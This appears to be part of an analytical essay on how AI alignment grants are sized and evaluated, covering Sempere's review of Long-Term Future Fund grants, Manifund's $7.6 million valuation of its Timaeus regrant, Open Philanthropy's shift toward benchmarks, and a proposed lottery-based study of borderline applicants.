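This calculation assumes that the researcher keeps doing the same work after it becomes pointless. People-based funding is supposed to prevent that by letting researchers change direction. ARIA's experience is a good argument against committing £18 million to a fixed plan, but a much weaker one against promising a capable person several years of salary. Someone who can drop an obsolete project and start a better one may be especially valuable when the field is changing quickly.

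Short grants have drawbacks even if little time remains. A researcher with six months of funding who needs two months to get a decision on the next grant must apply after four months. If an idea takes nine months to test, the researcher will have no results to show by then, and so has good reason to choose a quick experiment that is almost certain to yield a paper or a blog post. If each application takes three weeks, applying for six-month grants would also take 18 weeks over three years, about 12% of the time, compared with six weeks for two 18-month grants.

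Much of this dispute is about how many years are left, which no funder knows. But a funder who expects only three more useful years could still sensibly offer two-year awards, and one who expects twenty might still start newcomers on six months. A short first grant is a cheap way to test someone with no track record, like the first stage of an investment in a new company. The case for a second short grant is much weaker once the person has shown good judgment.

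A funder could also keep awards fairly short but promise a year's notice before support ends. For a researcher paid $100,000 a year, the funder would pay at most $100,000 after deciding not to renew. The notice would give the researcher time to finish a difficult experiment or find another job, and the funder would not have to guess what alignment research will look like in seven years.

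## What is known about the results of alignment grants

Funders of alignment research choose the length and size of their grants with little evidence about how earlier grants turned out. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Nuño Sempere, 2021), one of the few public counts of grant outcomes, covers only 23 grants. The Long-Term Future Fund made them in November 2018 and April 2019, when it had begun to take more speculative bets.

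### Sempere's review of 23 grants

Sempere searched the web and two discussion forums for signs of what each grantee had done in the two years or more since the grant, then compared this with what one might have expected:

| Sempere's judgment | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
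| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of a possible conflict of interest.

Sempere put the success rate at 30% to 40%, but the table allows for a wider range. Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. If all six grants with very little information also succeeded, the share would be 74%. That is possible because Sempere followed up on some grantees who seemed to have produced nothing and learned that a few had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

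Sempere found the result disappointing at first, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk for hits-based giving. A success rate can't show this, because how well hits-based giving works depends on how valuable the best grants are. On Sempere's scale, a grant that slightly exceeds modest hopes gets the same grade as one that transforms the field.

Not all the grants were for research. One paid for a community center in Moscow, and another paid Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about alignment. Miles's earlier videos had averaged about 20,000 views, and the nine that followed the grant averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the video grant as more successful than expected, but noted that its value depends on whether the videos lead people to become researchers or donors, or change society in some other way.

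Grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed did much better than others. A funder could raise its success rate by supporting only these people, but it would miss newcomers who cannot afford to work unpaid first.

Sempere wrote an assessment of each grant and shared it with some of the fund's managers, but published only two as examples. Most grantees had probably taken reasonable risks, and a public verdict of failure could hurt them, especially if it was wrong. Keeping the other assessments private is a form of failure tolerance, but it also prevents other people from checking the judgments or learning from the failures.

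Some later grantees also asked for privacy. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported on 327 grants that the fund paid between January 2022 and April 2023. Of the recipients, 52 had asked the fund not to publish a report on their grant. By 2026 the fund had not published a payout report in a long time, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a guide to the field's donors.

### How $143,000 became $7.6 million

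Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) makes a much bolder claim about a single project, treating grants to its founders as if they had bought shares in a start-up. In August 2023, four Manifund regrantors gave a total of $143,000 to the researchers who went on to found Timaeus, which merged into the new alignment nonprofit Resolution in 2026.

Coefficient Giving granted Resolution $160 million. Manifund credits 20% of that to Timaeus and compares it with the $599,700 that Timaeus raised from all its donors in 2023:

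20% × $160 million = $32 million

$32 million ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53

53 × $143,000 ≈ $7.6 million

On this reckoning, one early bet would more than repay the $5.2 million that Manifund's whole regranting program had cost.

Manifund considers 20% conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. The claim would still hold if the share were 14%, but not if it were much lower.

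The calculation also assumes that Timaeus sold the same share of its imaginary equity every year, and it ignores what later sales do to early investors. When a start-up issues new shares, its existing investors own a smaller part of it. Timaeus raised more money in 2024 and 2025 before the merger in 2026. If donors had received a tenth of the organization in each of those three years, Manifund's stake would be worth

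$7.6 million × 0.9³ ≈ $5.5 million

If they had received a fifth each year, it would be worth $3.9 million, less than the program cost. Nobody can say which figure is right, because Timaeus never sold any shares.

A more basic problem is that the $160 million is what Coefficient Giving has agreed to spend, not the value of anything Resolution has achieved. Manifund's stake would still be valued at $7.6 million if all of Resolution's research failed. Investors also guess when they price a company, but they can eventually check their guesses against its profits. MIRI's funding did not match its results, since Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI in the same year that MIRI's director said its newer research had largely failed.

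Later grants are some evidence of quality, because other funders have looked at the work and liked it, but those funders don't judge independently. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a review for Manifund, Richardson explains that Evan Hubinger, the main regrantor for Timaeus, had mentored its founder, Jesse Hoogland. Hoogland believes Manifund's public support helped significantly in winning later money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. If each funder is reassured by the previous funder's decision, a very large grant may depend partly on one person's early opinion.

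Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have found the later money anyway. If so, the regrant mainly let the team start some months sooner, which is worth much less than a share of everything that followed.

A more direct test is whether the grant met its original aim, which was to find out if it was worth studying how structure forms inside a neural network as it learns. Richardson thinks Hoogland's team showed that it was, and points to several papers and to evidence for the sudden changes during training that were central to the idea. Richardson admits to having little expertise in this research, so specialists with no connection to Timaeus or its funders would be better judges.

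### Choosing the best examples

Manifund presented Timaeus as the first of several successes when it sought donations for its 2026 program. It argued that because giving is hits-based, "looking at a few successes can prove the value" of regranting. Manifund chose the examples partly by asking the AI model Claude to rank its past grants.

One success can make up for many failures, so choosing the best example can be fair. But it makes measurement errors much more serious. Suppose 100 grants are equally good, and an evaluator has a 5% chance of overrating each one tenfold. About five grants will look like hits, and a list of the best grants will consist entirely of overrated ones.

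Some other examples are more convincing because outsiders use what the projects made. Manifund's regrantors gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use its tools for studying the inside of AI models. A $190,000 grant paid for a set of 3,600 questions that test whether a model has dangerous knowledge, and researchers who try to remove such knowledge from models now use the set as a standard test.

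Manifund has discussed weaker grants too. In a review, Richardson named three that seemed poor uses of regranting, including $250,000 that a regrantor gave to a project at his own organization. Richardson mostly objected that these projects could have found money elsewhere, not that they had failed. Manifund publishes all its regrants, so an outsider could score every one instead of starting with the best.

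### Why Manifund counts later funding

Manifund wants donors who spot good projects early to gain influence, as successful investors do. It also thinks nonprofit funders too often wait for one another to pay, which leaves new organizations short of money. Counting the funding a project later receives gives credit to whoever funded it first.

The idea comes from "impact markets", in which investors pay for a charitable project at the start and a larger funder later buys the results from them if the project does well. Manifund was founded partly to create such markets. It admits in *What happened to impact markets* that its small trials "didn't pan out" because the sums were too small to justify the complexity. It now hopes to persuade donors by publishing calculations with pretend money.

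In a real impact market, though, the larger funder would pay for what Timaeus had already achieved, whereas Coefficient Giving is paying for work that Resolution has yet to do. Over many grants, Manifund's measure could show which regrantors are good at finding organizations before large funders do, which is a useful skill. But a regrantor could also score well by guessing what Coefficient Giving will like.

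### Was Open Philanthropy's portfolio as risky as its doctrine?

A list of grants can show what kinds of bets a funder is making before results arrive. A forum user spent a few hours sorting the grants in Open Philanthropy's public database for *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*. The user counted $28 million for technical AI safety in 2024 and classified 68% of it as funding for evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI systems can do. Spending on everything else was on course to reach $10.8 million that year, down from $43.4 million in 2023 and $62.1 million in 2022.

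The user worried that the money would help people understand when dangerous AI systems appear without stopping anyone from building them.

These figures are rough because the user classified most grants by their names alone, and the database generally leaves out money that Open Philanthropy directs for other donors. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) gives a total of roughly $50 million for technical safety research in 2024, with about $25 million spent on benchmarks for AI agents, which would be half the money rather than two-thirds.

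A grant portfolio with a large share of benchmarks isn't necessarily cautious. A competent team that promises a benchmark will usually deliver one, so the scientific risk is lower than in searching for a new theory of alignment. But most benchmarks may have no effect on what developers do. If a test has a 95% chance of working but only a 5% chance of persuading a company to hold back a dangerous model, the grant is still risky. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* argues that governments need reliable measurements of AI's abilities and that existing tests are not good enough to provide them.

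The fall in other technical spending is harder to reconcile with hits-based giving. Berger attributes it to Open Philanthropy's trouble hiring senior staff and its "disappointment with the returns" on earlier technical grants. Berger now thinks Open Philanthropy spent too slowly, because it took too long to see that progress in AI was making technical research more useful.

Berger's comment is the closest thing to an overall verdict from the field's largest funder, but it does not identify the disappointing grants or explain how staff judged them. It also suggests a limit to Open Philanthropy's tolerance of failure, since the funder could forgive an individual grantee, as it did with MIRI, and still hold back from a whole area of research after poor results. Researchers in that area would then find it harder to get their next grant, even if their own failures were forgiven.

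The mix has changed since then. Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research included sections on "trust from first principles" and alternative approaches. The $160 million for Resolution, much of whose research is theoretical, equals about 16% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to technical safety, security and field-building in 2026.

Newer breakdowns don't show how much of the field's money goes to such long shots. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that about 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations went to AI, but doesn't divide this by type of research. AI assigned most of the labels in Trace, Manifund's much larger database of donations, and some of the totals are guesses.

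Published papers provide indirect evidence. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that agent foundations, the kind of theory MIRI once pursued, fell from 17.6% of AI safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, while work on attacking, defending and restricting models grew from 18% to 60%. The 2020 share of agent foundations is unreliable because it may come from as few as 34 papers, six of them on that topic. The 2025 share still suggests that very theoretical work had become rare before Resolution received its grant.

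### Why alignment grants are hard to score

Alignment research has no agreed measure of progress. ARPA-E could check whether a battery met its target for cost per kilowatt-hour, and a medical funder can eventually count patients who live longer, but alignment researchers disagree about which problems matter and therefore about who has made progress. In a discussion of *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, for example, one commenter rejected counts of papers as a measure and argued that researchers outside the companies had probably done more for safety in total.

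Much alignment research is also meant for AI systems that do not exist yet. A training method that works on current models may fail on more capable ones, and a theorem with no present use may become very important. A funder that waits to find out may learn too late to change its grants. Even if powerful AI systems turn out to be safe, it will be hard to tell which research helped make them safe.

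Some safety research may also make AI more capable, which many people in the field think increases the danger. Richardson raised this concern about a $200,000 regrant to Epoch AI for a new benchmark. Companies can train reasoning models on tasks whose answers a computer can score, so a harder benchmark may help them build stronger models as well as measure them. Epoch kept the details confidential, which made the risk hard to judge, and Richardson acknowledged people disagree about whether faster progress is harmful.

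A failed grant of this kind can cost far more than its price. Suppose a $200,000 grant has a 10% chance of producing benefits worth $4 million. Its expected value after subtracting the cost is

(0.10 × $4 million) − $200,000 = $200,000

If it also has a 5% chance of doing $10 million of harm, its expected value falls to

$200,000 − (0.05 × $10 million) = −$300,000

An evaluator who counts only successes and money spent would approve of a harmful grant that the funder should have refused. A success rate like Sempere's has the same flaw, since a project can exceed expectations and still do harm.

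### Adoption and other proxies

One reason to expect better evidence in future, according to Berger, is that AI models are now capable enough for researchers to test specific predictions about the risks of advanced AI and try countermeasures. A method that keeps working as models improve is more promising than one that has to be replaced with each new model, though it could still fail later.

Funders can also look at who uses the work they fund. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists several examples. Developers and government institutes use Cybench, a test of hacking ability that Coefficient Giving funded at Stanford, to check models before release. The UK AI Security Institute has taken up Redwood Research's work on controlling misbehaving AI systems.

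Adoption is a better measure than later funding, because developers and government testers have to put their own time into using a tool. It matters especially in alignment because a safety method can do little good if the companies that build the most powerful models ignore it. But companies may prefer methods that are cheap or improve their products, and a theory that would help only with future systems will show no adoption. Wide use of Cybench also doesn't show that anyone has delayed a model because of its score on the benchmark. A record of decisions that test results changed would be stronger evidence, though companies may not want to publish one.

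Coefficient Giving also points to MATS, a training program whose organizers report that 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security. MATS chooses people who already want such careers, so many would probably have found jobs in the field without it. Comparing alumni with narrowly rejected applicants would give a better estimate of the program's effect.

Citations have a different bias. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety and reliability research than leading universities did. Their research may be better, but they also have more famous models and more computing power. A funder that relied on citations could undervalue the independent researchers whom companies are least likely to support.

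### An evaluation that funders could run now

The Long-Term Future Fund could learn more from applicants it has turned down. In *The grant decision boundary*, the fund describes fictionalized versions of grants it narrowly accepted or rejected. Its managers can therefore identify the real applications. An evaluator could follow both groups of applicants for three years and ask specialists to judge each person's best work, without telling them who had received a grant. The specialists could also say whether any of the work had made AI more dangerous.

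Some rejected applicants would find other funding. The evaluator should record this but keep those applicants in the comparison, because the fund needs to know how much its grant added to what recipients would have achieved without it.

Such a study would need a fairly large sample. Suppose 40% of the rejected applicants and 60% of the successful ones produce something the specialists consider useful. The study would need about 97 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. In the 16 months that Bergal and colleagues covered, the fund made 327 grants and rejected roughly as many applications after full consideration. The 97 applications closest to the funding cutoff on each side would be about 30% of each group, too many to call them all borderline, and some of the projects had nothing to do with alignment. The evaluator would therefore have to combine several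 years of applications.

The two groups would still differ slightly, because managers preferred the applicants they funded. In future rounds, the fund could remove this difference by using a lottery to choose among applicants its managers can't rank. If the managers really can't tell which applicants are better, the lottery would not lower the expected quality of the grants.

Forecasts like those Open Philanthropy's staff make could inform the comparison. But *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, by an employee of a company that sells forecasting software, points out that a donor's choice to fund a project is a sign that the project is good. A forecast of success therefore reflects both the project's quality and the effect of the money. Staff could instead give two probabilities of success for each borderline applicant, one with the grant and one without. The evaluator could then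 score the first for applicants who won the lottery and the second for those who lost.

A large funder could test its forecasts of hits in a similar way. Coefficient Giving's website lists 226 AI safety grants for 2025, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. If staff had given these grants an average 5% chance of becoming a hit, with "hit" defined in advance, they should expect about 11 hits. If the forecasts were correct and the outcomes independent, the chance of seeing three or fewer would be less than 1%. But many of the grants rely on the same assumptions about AI, so a shortfall might come from a single mistaken assumption.

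Coefficient Giving could publish the forecast and actual number of hits without naming any grantee. This would avoid the harm that led Sempere to withhold most of the assessments, though outsiders would need an independent auditor to confirm that staff had not changed the definition of a hit afterwards.
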